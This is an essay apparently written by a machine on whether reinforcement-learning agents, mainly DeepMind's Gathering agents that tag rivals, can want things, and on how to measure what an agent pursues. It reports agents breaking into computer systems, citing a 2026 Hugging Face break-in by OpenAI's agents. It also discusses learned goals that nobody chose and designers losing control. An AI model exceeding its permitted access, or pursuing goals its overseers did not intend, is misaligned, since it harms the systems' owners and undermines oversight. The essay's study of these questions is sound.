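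Butlin's talk *Reinforcement learning and valenced conscious experience* sets out conditions for experiences that feel good or bad, which can help us judge how close these machines come to feeling pleasure. Such an experience must be conscious, pick out something present or imagined, such as a taste or a view, and prompt a response that treats that thing as good or bad, such as seeking it again. Butlin adds, more tentatively, that the experience should feed into further thought rather than cause the action directly.

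The Gathering agent has little that could meet these conditions. The reward only adjusts the network after it has chosen its move, so the network never registers the apple as good. Its eight scores are unlikely to meet them either. They are the network's final outputs, and Butlin compares the outputs of such networks to feelings of motivation, which don't count as experiences of something as good or bad.

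A planner comes closer to wanting something. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, uses a network to evaluate positions that might arise later in the game, and these evaluations influence its next move. A planner in Gathering would similarly evaluate a possible future in which its rival is gone. That might satisfy the conditions about how the state works, but the pleasure-based theory requires a feeling, and planning is no evidence that the planner is conscious.

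Another proposed requirement is that the machine have something to lose. *Desire homuncularism*, an abstract that develops ideas from the anthropologist Terrence Deacon and from Dennett's later work, argues that real caring has to be built from parts that care in simpler ways. Dennett, whose earlier account makes it easiest to credit a machine with desires, had come to suggest this stricter requirement by 2017. The abstract compares a company with a volunteer club. A company that replaces an employee still pursues profit, but a club's aims come from its members and change when members join or leave. AlphaGo is more like the company. It has a complex model of the game, but it has no "skin in the game", and its goal isn't built from anything its parts care about.

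The Gathering agent has even less at stake. It collects fewer apples when it is timed out, but it doesn't need apples to keep running, and a thousand hits would not damage its network. On this view none of the three machines wants anything, though a machine with the right kind of organisation could. The view explains why many people feel that a program cannot really care about its score. It also rests on a strong claim about parts, which the abstract supports more by analogy than by evidence.

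Butlin responds to a related argument that only living things which maintain themselves can have experiences that feel good or bad. Butlin argues that animals have such experiences about events that don't concern their own survival, such as reproduction, and that a non-living system could replicate the internal processes that produce them. If this is right, a system can have feelings without having a stake in its own survival, but it doesn't follow that any existing machine has them.

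### The three machines compared

| What wanting requires | Turret | Gathering agent | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascribing wants helps to predict it | Barely, since its rule predicts it as well | Yes, for something like green squares | Yes |
| Wants unify behaviour that otherwise has little in common | No | Probably, for collecting apples | Yes |
| A disposition to bring something about | Yes | Yes | Yes |
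| A disposition to do what it believes will bring something about | No | Doubtful, as it has no separate beliefs | Yes |
| Treating something as a reward that drives learning | No | Only while it learns, and if the reward code is part of it | Only while it learns, and if the reward code is part of it |
| Attributing reward or expected value to something | No | Yes | Yes |
| Learned sensitivity to instrumental value | No | Yes | Yes, and it acts for something like reasons |
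| Felt pleasure and displeasure | No | No sign of it | No sign of it |
| Caring built from parts that care | No | No | No |

The turret clearly wants something only on the simple dispositional account, and the Radioman case is a good reason to reject that account. The Gathering agent has a better claim to wanting something because, unlike the turret, it learned to do what brings apples and would have learned to do something else if that had brought them. It is fair to say that the agent wants apples if "wants" means only this, but not if the word also implies that the agent has apples in mind or would be worse off without them.

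### Wanting apples and wanting to harm

Wanting the apples is different from wanting to hurt the rival. Philosophers call a desire intrinsic if it is for something at least partly for its own sake. On most accounts that grant the agent a desire, tagging is instrumental instead. A hit brings no reward, so on Arpaly and Schroeder's theory the agent does not intrinsically desire it. For Haas, a hit has only expected value. For Butlin, the agent fires because firing led to more reward later.

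The dispositional accounts are less clear-cut because they depend on what the agent would do in other situations. If training produced an agent that removes rivals whenever it can, even when this means collecting fewer apples, it is disposed to bring about a rival's absence, not merely to take advantage of it. Tagging, at first a means, would have become something like an end. Wanting a rival out of the way is still different from wanting it to suffer a loss.

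Bennett has a rule for telling such desires apart. Suppose a monkey cries out and its companions climb a tree. It may have wanted them to believe a leopard was nearby, or it may only have wanted them to climb. To support the first explanation, an observer would need a range of cases in which the monkey's behaviour tends to produce the belief but doesn't always tend to send the others up a tree. By the same rule, evidence of hostility would have to include behaviour that harms the rival without also clearing it away from the apples. Gathering offers almost no opportunity for this, because an agent can affect its rival only by tagging it, getting in its way or taking apples first, and each of these can also leave more apples for the agent.

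In the button test by Hughes and colleagues, agents could remove another player's apples without gaining any, and only the "envious" agents did so. On a reward-based account, those agents are averse to being behind, and the other player's loss directly reduces their disadvantage. This aversion is narrower than hostility because the envy term is zero for an agent that is already ahead, so such an agent would gain nothing from making its rival poorer.

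Hostility in people usually involves more than a preference about outcomes. In Agnieszka Jaworska's account, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, caring about someone includes acting for that person's good for its own sake, paying attention to the person's welfare, and feeling glad, sorry, afraid or relieved depending on how the person fares. Hatred would presumably involve similar attention, but with the opposite aims and feelings. No one has identified any emotions in the Gathering agent, and it receives no information about its rival's score. McCarthy thought that programmers could probably make computers exhibit love and hate, but that intelligent behaviour would not require either.

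## Whether being programmed rules out wanting

Under several accounts of desire, the Gathering agent can be said to want apples, at least in a thin sense. A critic can raise an objection to all of them that is much older than Gathering. People designed the game and trained the agent, the critic says, so whatever it seems to want is only what they put there.

### Loukides's argument

Written out in steps, the argument that Loukides made in 2017 runs as follows:

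1. Machines learn only what people teach them.
2. The researchers gave the agents a game in which players may shoot.
3. It is therefore no surprise that the agents shot.
4. An unsurprising result tells us nothing.
5. The shooting therefore tells us nothing about AI.

Loukides leaves the link between surprise and information unstated, but the conclusion depends on it.

None of these steps involves desire. To conclude that the agents want nothing, a critic has to add that a machine cannot want what people taught it to pursue. Loukides does not add this, and part of the essay suggests otherwise. He predicts that a computer would shoot only as part of "an efficient strategy for winning", not out of reflex, fear or fun. That explains the shots by what they achieve, which is close to what people mean when they say the agent fired to get apples.

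The claim about the rules is true, since the beam made shots possible. But every agent had the beam, so it cannot explain why some agents fired more than others.

Whether machines learn only what people teach them depends on what counts as teaching. DeepMind's researchers gave the agent feedback only through the reward. Turing (1950) had pointed out that the amount of information a teacher can convey this way is roughly limited to the number of rewards and punishments. In a Gathering episode that is at most 1,000 yes-or-no signals, and none of them distinguishes a shot from a step onto bare ground, because both bring a reward of 0. The agent learned to use the beam from what happened after it fired, which depended partly on a rival that was also learning. The researchers taught the agent in the sense that they set up the conditions for learning, but nobody conveyed to it what it learned about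 shooting.

### Lovelace's remark and Turing's reply

In the 1840s Ada Lovelace wrote that the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage had designed, had "no pretensions to originate anything" and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". Turing quoted the remark a century later and accepted that it fit the evidence Lovelace had, but it does not follow that no machine could ever learn.

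Turing also considered a variant of the objection, that a machine can never surprise us. He replied that machines often surprised him, mostly because he had calculated carelessly what they would do. He thought the objection rested on the false assumption that a mind that knows a fact immediately knows all its consequences. People who assume this see no value in working out consequences. The same assumption lies behind the claim that an unsurprising result tells us nothing. Even if the shooting followed from Gathering's rules, somebody still had to find out that it did, and under which settings.

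A program's ability to surprise people is poor evidence that it wants anything. Turing wrote a small program for the Manchester computer that answered any sixteen-digit number with another number, and he defied anyone to work out from its answers how it would reply to a new one. Nobody would say that the program wanted anything; it was unpredictable because observers didn't know how it worked.

Turing's remarks on learning bear more directly on Gathering. He proposed building a simple "child machine" and educating it, partly with signals that make recent behaviour more or less likely to recur. He noted that these definitions of reward and punishment do not presuppose any feelings in the machine. He also asked how learning can change a machine's rules if those rules completely describe how it will react. He answered that the basic rules, which he compared to the United States Constitution,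 stay fixed while learning changes lesser ones. In Gathering, the programmers wrote the formula for correcting the estimates, which never changes, but they did not write the network's final numbers, which result from changes made throughout training.

Turing wrote that a learning machine's teacher "will often be very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside". Lovelace wrote of "whatever we *know how* to order", and DeepMind's researchers knew how to order the training without needing to know how to order an attack.

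### Wiener and Samuel in 1960

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, disputed the popular belief that a machine can produce only what someone put into it. His evidence was programs that learned to play checkers. They scored possible moves by factors such as the number and mobility of the pieces, and between games they calculated which weighting of those factors best fitted the games they had won. After 10 to 20 hours of play, such programs could beat the people who wrote them. Wiener concluded that their makers no longer had fully effective control of them.

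Arthur Samuel, an engineer who had written a checkers program at IBM, replied in the same journal, *Science*, that September. In a passage reprinted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he denied that a machine has a will. Its apparent intentions, he wrote, are either the programmer's own or "subsidiary intentions derived from these" by rules the programmer specified.

Wiener's example does not refute this. The checkers program found better means than its programmer had, but it still played to win, which was the aim the programmer had chosen. Wiener's own warning also assumes that people supply the machine's purpose. He urged them to make sure that "the purpose put into the machine" is the one they really desire, and imagined a bottle factory, programmed for maximum output, that bankrupts its owner with unsaleable bottles. The two men disagreed more about control. Wiener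 accepted that people could in principle understand any machine they built, but he thought they might understand it too late to stop it.

Samuel's description fits the attacks in Gathering fairly well. The designers made apples the aim, and removing a rival serves that aim. The description does not fit the sphere-visiting agent that kept following a misleading guide. Its programmers specified the learning rules, as Samuel requires, but they did not intend the agent to follow a guide when doing so lost points. An agent's aim can therefore derive from its programmers' rules without deriving from their intentions.

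Samuel added that anyone who disagreed must either believe in magic or believe that human will is an illusion and people are as mechanical as machines. He overlooked the possibility that a wholly mechanical system could have aims of its own. People could be such systems without their wills being illusions.

### What triggers a shot and what structured the agent to fire

In *Psychological vs. Biological Explanations of Behavior*, Dretske (2004) distinguishes two kinds of cause that an explanation of behaviour can cite. A triggering cause is an event that the effect regularly follows. A structuring cause is whatever makes that trigger produce that effect. In Dretske's example, moving a computer mouse triggers the cursor's movement, while the hardware and programming explain why moving the mouse has this result rather than another.

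The distinction separates questions that the dispute over Gathering tends to merge:

| Machine | What triggers a shot | What structured the machine to respond with a shot |
|---|---|---|
| Turret with a hand-written rule | Something comes near | A programmer wrote the rule |
| Agent that learned to fire for apples | The picture shows the rival in the line of fire | Designers set up the game and the training, and in training shots led to more apples |

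The agent's structuring causes form a sequence, from the designers' choices to the apples that followed its shots in training. "Its designers trained it to do that" describes the earlier part of the sequence, and "it fires in order to get apples" the later part. Both can be true, and the designers' choices help to explain why the agent fires for apples.

The results of the turret's past shots had no influence on its firing rule, so if its shots have a purpose, the purpose is the programmer's. If shooting had never brought any benefit, the turret would still fire, while a learning agent would probably stop, as McKee and colleagues' selfish agents did.

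Dretske, who was mainly interested in people, wanted to show that what a person's thoughts represent can help explain an action even though biological events trigger it. For example, a nerve impulse moves the arm, but past learning explains why seeing a glass triggers that impulse.

Critics doubt that the meaning of a network's internal states explains how training shaped the network. In Gathering, training would have made the same corrections whether or not any part of the network stood for "more apples".

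### A robot that guards a sleeper

Someone could accept all this and still hold that the agent's purpose is not really its own. Philosophers call the way thoughts and words are about things "intentionality", and some distinguish original from derived intentionality. An encyclopedia entry on whales has the derived kind, since it is about whales only because people write and read it that way. On this view, collecting apples is the agent's purpose only in the sense that telling the time is a clock's purpose.

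Dennett answered with a thought experiment. A person who wants to see the twenty-fifth century plans to sleep until then in a capsule. A fixed shelter could not move away from danger, so the person builds a large robot to carry the capsule, find energy and avoid threats for centuries. The sleeper cannot steer the robot, and it may have to compete or cooperate with robots that guard other sleepers. It therefore needs to work out its own goals as circumstances change, all meant to keep the sleeper alive. Some of its projects may be unwise, and another robot might even talk it into abandoning its mission.

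Defenders of the borrowed-purpose view say that the robot's goals, however elaborate, still belong to the sleeper. Dennett replied that organisms are in the same position as the robot, because they are what Richard Dawkins called survival machines for their genes. If the robot's goals are borrowed because someone built it to keep something else going, human goals look borrowed too. In *Postscript, 1994*, Dennett (1994) recalled being dumbfounded that philosophers dismissed or ignored this suggestion as too radical, when the biology behind it was uncontroversial.

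The biology does not settle the philosophical question, though. Natural selection has no plans or desires for humans to borrow, so a defender can say that human purposes are original, while the robot's are borrowed from the sleeper. But if that is right, real purposes can arise from a process that has none. It is then harder to deny that they could arise from training, which also strengthens whatever works without anyone choosing each result. Gathering falls between the robot and natural selection, because people deliberately chose the reward but did not plan the individual shots.

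Given Dennett's comparison, the critic has to explain what human origins supply that a machine's origins cannot, though the comparison does not show that any machine wants anything. The critic might answer that human origins supply feeling, or having something at stake. But then the objection is that the machine lacks those things, and the fact that it was programmed is irrelevant.

### How much "the programmers specified it" covers

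The sentence is true of some parts of the story and false of others:

| Part of the story | Did the programmers specify it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| An apple is worth 1 point | Yes, literally | The number is in the code |
| The agent can fire a beam | Yes, literally | The beam is in the action set |
| The agent attacks when apples are scarce | Only indirectly | The policy came out of training under their rules, without an instruction to attack |
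| The agent has a learned goal that nobody chose, such as hitting anything red | No | On the training maps, the reward fits other goals equally well |

A critic could answer "yes" in every row, arguing that the code, the starting numbers and the random choices in training together fix every number in the finished network. But this treats "specified" as a synonym for "caused". Johnson and Verdicchio (2017) illustrate the difference in *Reframing AI Discourse* with a common kind of random number generator, which applies a formula to the time on the computer's clock. Even its designers cannot predict the output without knowing exactly when it started. They specified the formula, but it would be odd to say they specified the number 7 whenever a 7 came up.

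The rows also have different remedies. A programmer can change the reward or remove the beam by editing the code, but has to change the incentives and train again to change the attacking policy. A goal that nobody chose is harder to correct because somebody first has to discover it.

### Who answers for the agent's conduct

Johnson and Verdicchio worry that talk of autonomous machines hides the people involved. Researchers who call a program autonomous mean roughly that it chooses its actions while it runs, based on the conditions around it and without human intervention. Many people outside the field take the word to mean something closer to human freedom, and picture a machine with its own will and interests. Johnson and Verdicchio use the term "sociotechnical blindness" for the related failure to notice the people who design, fund, launch and monitor AI. They propose using "AI system"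 to mean the program together with those people and the institutions around them. A military drone, for instance, may select targets by itself, but somebody decides when and where to launch it. Timaite and Castelle, in *Agents without Agency*, also dispute the assumption that agency is purely a property of an individual system.

Johnson and Verdicchio also argue that even a machine that learns stays within the bounds of its program and hardware. A Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner, may take an unpredictable route across the floor but will not climb the walls. These limits are reassuring only if the machine has a narrow set of actions. An agent in Gathering can take only eight actions, while an agent that can run any command on a computer has far fewer limits. Johnson and Verdicchio criticised the researcher Steve Omohundro for imagining a chess-playing robot that breaks into computers to gain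 resources, and wrote that such machines were impossible with the computing of the foreseeable future. The break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in 2026 contradicts that prediction, but it doesn't contradict their point about people, since people had given the agents their tools and their task.

Designers can be responsible for an agent's conduct whether or not it has desires. Owners have to answer for a bite by a dog that may well have wanted to bite, and operators have to answer for a load dropped by a crane, which wants nothing. Their responsibility depends on what they did, what they could have foreseen and what precautions they took. The Oxford Internet Institute's *AI is not an agent* rejects the historian Yuval Harari's statement that AI is an agent and not a tool, but neither label would release the people who build and deploy an AI system from responsibility for it.

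The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines can leave a "responsibility gap". In his example, AIBO, a robot dog, learns that galloping saves its battery and then runs into a child. Matthias held that nobody could have foreseen this, so nobody is responsible. Johnson and Verdicchio reply that designers who gave the dog a goal of saving power and the ability to gallop should also have programmed it to avoid obstacles.

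The reply is convincing for collisions, which any designer of a running robot should expect. It is weaker for a goal that nobody chose, because designers cannot write a safeguard against a goal they don't know about. They can still test the agent before release and watch it afterwards. Johnson and Verdicchio say that more testing or closer observation might have prevented a Microsoft chatbot from picking up racial slurs from Twitter users. Wiener's point about speed is a reason to test early, since a fast machine may do damage before anyone understands what it is doing.

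In *Reinforcement Learning and the Limits of Moral Responsibility*, Sripada argues that the agent itself could not deserve blame. Suppose an agent's reward function gives more reward for cheese than for grapes. The agent may choose grapes by accident or out of ignorance, but if it knows what its actions lead to and makes no mistakes, it will choose cheese. It also cannot learn a different reward function, because that function is the standard by which it learns. Adding random choices only makes the agent less predictable, and adding a higher-order reward function that selects the ordinary one raises the same problem for the higher-order function. Sripada concludes that an agent with a bad reward function is not truly responsible for the bad things it does, and accepts that the same would hold for people if human minds work this way, which Sripada calls an open empirical question.

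The argument depends on the reward function determining what the agent seeks for its own sake, but agents such as the one in CoinRun show that a trained agent can pursue something else. An agent that acquired its goal by accident during training did not choose that goal either, so the mismatch is no reason to blame the agent instead of the people who trained and released it.

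## How to test what an agent is pursuing

Watching an agent play is an unreliable way to find out what goal it has learned, because the same moves can serve many goals. This problem is familiar from inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to work out the reward behind an agent's policy. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell described the problem in 2000. In the most extreme case they pointed out, a reward of zero everywhere could explain any behaviour, because every policy would earn the same amount and so be optimal.

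Some ambiguity about an agent's reward is harmless. Doubling the reward for every apple, for example, doesn't change which policy is best. Other ambiguity can be reduced with more data, since an observer who watched a perfectly rational agent in every possible version of a game could narrow down its reward. But in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) identified an ambiguity that remains when observers don't know how rational the agent is, however many environments they see.

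They divide an agent into a reward R and a planner p, which is whatever turns the reward into a policy π, so that p(R) = π. The observer sees only π, and many pairs of planner and reward produce it. Applied to a Gathering agent, these pairs would all fit:

- a competent planner, with a reward for apples
- a perverse planner that always does the reverse of what the competent one would do, with a penalty for apples
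- a greedy planner that considers only the present step, with a reward for making whatever move the agent in fact makes
- an indifferent planner that makes those same moves for any reward, with a reward of zero

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that choosing the simplest pair doesn't help, measuring simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a pair. The perverse pair is about as simple as the competent one, because it only reverses two signs. The greedy and indifferent pairs are among the simplest, because describing them takes little more than a list of the agent's moves. The argument assumes a "reasonable" programming language, a notion with no agreed definition. They conclude that an observer has to make assumptions about the planner or the reward that cannot be inferred from behaviour alone.

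In Gathering, the training procedure gives some evidence of what the agent is pursuing. It strengthened moves that led to apples, so it would be very strange if it produced an agent that hates apples but always fails to avoid them. However, knowing the mechanism doesn't always favour the natural description. The network takes whichever action it scores highest, so it is more like a greedy planner than one with foresight.

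### Changing the game after training

If training rewarded several goals equally, researchers can't tell from the training procedure which one an agent is pursuing. They have to change the game and watch how the same trained agent responds. Leibo and colleagues came close to doing this. They trained separate agents for each level of scarcity, and to fill in their payoff tables, they matched agents from the extremes of scarcity and abundance in games at the other levels too. But they reported only what the agents earned in these games, not how often they fired.

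The table shows what the three hypotheses about the agent's goal predict for an agent that learned to fire when apples were scarce. The predictions assume that the agent can detect the change and knows what it means.

| Change to the game | Seeks apples | Seeks the rival's removal | Fires at red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apples become plentiful | Stops firing | Keeps firing | Keeps firing |
| The rival can no longer eat apples | Stops firing | Keeps firing | Keeps firing |
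| The rival turns from red to yellow | Keeps firing | Keeps firing | Stops firing |
| The agent can shut a gate to keep the rival out | Shuts the gate if that costs less than firing | Depends on whether being shut out counts as removal | Keeps firing when the rival is in line |

Two changes, plentiful apples and a yellow rival, would be enough to tell these three hypotheses apart. The other changes help test explanations that are not in the table. For example, an agent might have learned to fire at red when it sees little green. If the map were full of apples, it would stop firing, just as an apple-seeking agent would. Unlike an apple-seeking agent, it would keep firing at a rival that cannot eat, because the map would still be nearly bare.

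The test that comes closest to detecting aggression is to give the agent a gate that would secure the same apples as firing, with less effort. If the agent knows how to use the gate but keeps firing, it is not firing only to get apples.

These tests are harder to run than they appear in the table. If the rival stops eating but looks the same, a Gathering agent with learning switched off cannot detect the change, so it will fire as before even if it learned to fire to get apples. It also would not have learned what a gate is for. If the researchers switch learning back on, the apple reward will start to change the policy they are trying to examine. An agent that sought to remove its rival would lose apples by shooting at a harmless one, and might learn to stop. The researchers could instead mark harmless rivals visibly and include some in training, but they would then be testing a different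 agent from the one that trained without harmless rivals.

The colour test can also mislead, because an agent that ignores a yellow rival may have been firing at red for its own sake, or may have used red only to recognise its competitor. The researchers could check whether it still dodges the yellow rival's beam. If it dodges but never fires, it is less likely to have failed to recognise the rival. They should also switch off the random moves and test several agents, since chance affects what each one learns.

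### Whether the policy adapts

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) bases its definition of agency on interventions like these. It defines an agent as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would not adapt if the pipe were wider.

"Discovering Agents" illustrates the definition with a mouse on the middle square of three. The floor is icy, so the mouse moves in the direction it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. If the mouse chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, and if it chooses left, with probability 0.3. If the experimenters start putting the cheese on the left nine times in ten, and the mouse has a chance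 to learn this, it should switch to choosing left. It should also switch if the cheese is still usually on the right but the ice changes so that the mouse usually slips.

Experimenters can also distinguish ends from means by changing the setup so that the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets the cheese. If the mouse then stops adapting to changes in the ice, its position mattered only as a way to get the cheese.

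In Gathering, the researchers could test what an agent is pursuing by pairing it with a rival that cannot eat apples and varying the length of the time-out. An agent that valued the rival's absence for its own sake would still have a reason to adjust its firing as the time-out changed, while an agent that valued only apples would not.

The trained Gathering network is not an agent by this definition, because its policy is frozen and won't adapt if shots start to have different effects. Kenton and colleagues say that the training process is generally the agent. They treat thermostats similarly, because a thermostat won't adapt if somebody replaces the heater with a cooler, but its designers would have built it differently if they had known.

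In the scarcity experiment, Leibo and colleagues lengthened the time-out, which changed what a hit achieves, and training produced agents that fired more. Kenton and colleagues look for this kind of adaptation, but here it occurred in the training process rather than in the network. Butlin's account leads to the opposite conclusion about the network.

Kenton and colleagues prove that their method correctly identifies agents and what they value, but only under strong assumptions. One is that every agent responds optimally to every change, which real learners often fail to do. A network too small to learn to aim might not fire more often when time-outs became longer, and the method would then wrongly suggest that time-outs were irrelevant to the network's goal.

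### Scoring how well a goal predicts behaviour

Two other measures put numbers on Dennett's intentional stance. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, calculate the probability that a system is an agent and not a device. A device, in their sense, is something best described by a rule that links inputs to outputs, while an agent is best described by a goal that it pursues with occasional mistakes. Starting from even odds, they use

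P(agent | moves) = A / (A + D)

where A is the probability of the observed moves if the system is some kind of agent, and D is their probability if it is some kind of device. The researchers tested this on a triangle moving around a grid that contained four balloons. The table gives −ln D and −ln A, so a lower number means a better explanation.

| What the triangle did | As a device | As an agent | Better described as |
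|---|---|---|---|
| Ran in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | a device |
| Went straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | an agent |
| Took 66 steps to a balloon 36 steps away | 83.5 | 72.0 | an agent |
| Moved at random for 100 steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | a device, narrowly |

The gap of about 6.85 for the direct route means odds of roughly 940 to 1 in favour of an agent. The long route still counted as agent-like because the balloon was hard to reach by accident.

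Orseau and colleagues point out that it can be natural to describe a system in terms of goals even if it only reacts to what is in front of it. Their example is the part of AlphaGo that proposes moves without searching ahead. Describing its mechanism takes a long list of seemingly arbitrary numbers, but "it wants to win at the game of go" is short. An observer would classify a Gathering network as an agent for the same reason if the only alternative were to list all its numbers. The observer might not if they also considered a short rule such as "fire at red in the line of fire, otherwise step towards the nearest green". The researchers accept that the result depends on the observer's background knowledge and biases.

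The same kind of calculation shows why watching an agent for longer on its original map doesn't reveal its goal. Suppose the agent must clearly choose between a shot and an apple, and does what its goal requires nine times in ten. On a scarce map, "seeks apples" and "seeks the rival's removal" both give a shot a probability of 0.9, so even a thousand shots leave the odds between them unchanged. On a plentiful map, each choice of the apple multiplies the odds in favour of "seeks apples" by 0.9/0.1 = 9, so three such choices multiply them by 729.

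MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, measure how much better a particular goal predicts behaviour than random guessing does. They call the result maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. For a single decision it is

MEG = average of [ln q(chosen action) − ln(1/n)]

where n is the number of available actions and q is the probability that a model of a goal-seeker gives to the action the system chose. The model can be more or less competent, and the researchers use the level of competence that predicts best. Apart from its pursuit of the goal, the model is as random as possible. For a series of decisions, they add up the terms.

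In their example, another mouse goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. The best model also gives that choice a probability of 0.8, so the first term averages 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50. A random guess between two directions gives ln 0.5 = −0.69. The mouse's MEG is the difference, 0.19, while a mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69. With Gathering's eight actions, the maximum is ln 8 ≈ 2.08 per step.

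A trained Gathering agent would probably score well for apples on maps like those it trained on, but the score would not show what it was pursuing. A mouse that always ran away from the cheese would also score 0.69, because the measure doesn't distinguish seeking something from avoiding it. MacDermott and colleagues note that they could make the score negative for systems that do worse than chance.

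The measure can also fail to distinguish means from ends. The researchers prove that if a decision affects an outcome only through an intermediate step, the system scores at least as high for pursuing the step as for pursuing the outcome. If a shot affected the later harvest only by removing the rival, an agent's decisions to fire would score at least as high for removing the rival as for getting apples, even if it had learned to fire only to get apples.

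The score depends heavily on which outcomes the observer chooses to measure. An agent with a fixed response to every situation gets the maximum score for the goal of making exactly the moves it makes. This is Armstrong and Mindermann's greedy pair again. If the observer doesn't measure the outcome an agent pursues, the score may be misleadingly low. Easy goals also produce weaker evidence. In a small grid world, MacDermott and colleagues found that the score for the true goal fell as they enlarged the target area, even though every policy they tested was optimal. Similarly, collecting apples on a map full of them is weak evidence that an agent seeks apples, because it could hardly avoid collecting them.

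To measure MEG, researchers also need to be able to run different policies in the environment. The score describes behaviour only in the situations they test, and it can change when conditions do. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that looking inside a network might eventually be a better way to identify goals that persist across conditions.

### Evidence from inside networks

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Mini, Grietzer and colleagues looked inside a network from the group that ran the CoinRun experiment. The network had 3.5 million adjustable numbers and had learned to find cheese in a maze. During training, the cheese was always in the top right corner. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner.

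In about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the two places split, the researchers predicted the agent's destination from three distances, such as how far the cheese was from the split. They were right 82.4 per cent of the time, compared with 71.4 per cent for always guessing the cheese. The straight-line distance to the cheese helped to predict the choice even after they allowed for the number of steps needed to get there. They conclude that the network pursues more than one goal, depending on the context. If Gathering agents are similar, an agent could seek apples when its rival is far away and try to remove the rival when it is close, so asking which of the two it seeks may be too simple.

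About halfway through the network, the researchers found 11 channels (out of 128) whose activity tracked the location of the cheese. They then replaced the activity in these channels with activity from another maze. The agent's most likely move at the split changed in 40 per cent of cases when the cheese in the other maze was in a different place, compared with 11 per cent when it was in the same place.

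The researchers could also redirect the agent by setting one of the 32,768 values at that stage of the network to a high number. The agent then often ignored the real cheese and walked to the part of the maze that corresponded to the edited value. This shows that the information in these channels helped determine where the agent went. But the researchers could not send the agent everywhere they wanted, and moving the actual cheese worked better than any edit. The network must therefore also have tracked the cheese in ways they did not find.

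Researchers could run a similar experiment on a Gathering network by looking for units that respond to the amount of green in the picture. They would set those units to the values they take when the map is full of apples, then see whether the agent stopped firing at a rival on a bare map. If it did, they could rule out a policy of firing at red regardless of the apples, but not the more complicated reflex of firing at red when there is little green.

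Bush and colleagues looked in the Sokoban network for two things about each square of the board: the direction from which the agent would next enter the square, and the direction in which it would next push a box off it. Their classifiers had as few as 160 adjustable numbers and predicted these directions far better from the network's internal activity than from the board itself, so the network rather than the classifier was computing most of this information. The network's plans grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, in several places at once.

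The researchers had to guess in advance what a plan would look like, so the method could miss planning that a network represents differently. Knowing the plan also doesn't fully reveal the goal. A plan to push four boxes onto four targets fits both "solve the puzzle" and "cover the targets". Researchers could distinguish these goals only with a puzzle where achieving one doesn't achieve the other.

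### Language models that receive a goal in words

Researchers can give a language model a goal in its instructions and then ask how fully it pursues it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, define goal-directedness as a model's tendency to use its resources and abilities to achieve a given goal. They measure it as

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (best result its abilities allow − random result)

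Suppose a model has to build a tall tower. If random choices would produce a tower of 15 centimetres, the model is capable of 17, and it builds one of 16, its score is 0.5. A model with poor abilities can still score 1 by using them fully.

The researchers tested eight models in March and April 2025, and tested each one separately on each part of the task to find out what it could do. In one task, the model had to pick the two tallest blocks using measurements with random errors, which it could reduce by measuring again. Most models did not use their full abilities, often because they took too few measurements. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and prompts meant to motivate the models helped only somewhat. Newer models have since replaced all of these, so the scores don't show how current models would perform.

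This measure depends on knowing the goal in advance. A low score could mean that the model was careless or that it was pursuing something else. Everitt and colleagues also counted how often a model repeated a measurement when that was its only task, much as psychologists measure how long people persist. But they warn that a language model can get stuck repeating its own output, so a high count could reflect either deliberate effort or habit.

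In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied both the behaviour and the internals of GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. They asked it to move to a goal square on grids written as text. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, did not significantly change its performance, which suggests that it was not relying on accidental features of particular grids.

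In one version, a locked door blocked the way and the model had to fetch a key first, which it did every time. The researchers then removed the door, which made the key useless, much as tagging would be useless in Gathering if the rival could not eat. The model still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its mistaken moves were towards the key. On another map, two routes were equally short and one had a useless key on it. The model collected that key in about two thirds of runs. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that this competed with the goal in its instructions.

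They also trained a classifier to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal activity. The reconstructed maps were blurry, but on average 58 per cent of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed one. This suggests that many of the mistakes came from an inaccurate picture of the grid rather than a failure to pursue the goal. The method also partly avoids Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, because it provides evidence about the planner that does not come from behaviour.

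The evidence is not very strong. With only four possible moves, some of the mistakes would match the reconstructed map by chance, and overall the model's moves fitted the real grid slightly better than the reconstructed one. The researchers could change what the model did by editing its internal activity, but only when they edited every layer at once, at certain points in the text, so they have not established that the reconstructed map guides the model's moves.

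### From a goal to a desire

How much these tests reveal about desire depends on which account of desire we use. A high MEG score across many kinds of map would be strong evidence that an agent wants apples in Dennett's sense. Evidence from inside a network is more relevant to accounts that require beliefs, because it can show whether the network represents the results of its actions.

None of the measures tests for feeling. They also ignore an agent's history, which Butlin considers essential, so a Gathering agent and a second agent that had learned to copy its moves exactly would get the same MEG score on the same maps.

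## Violence among language-model agents in simulated towns

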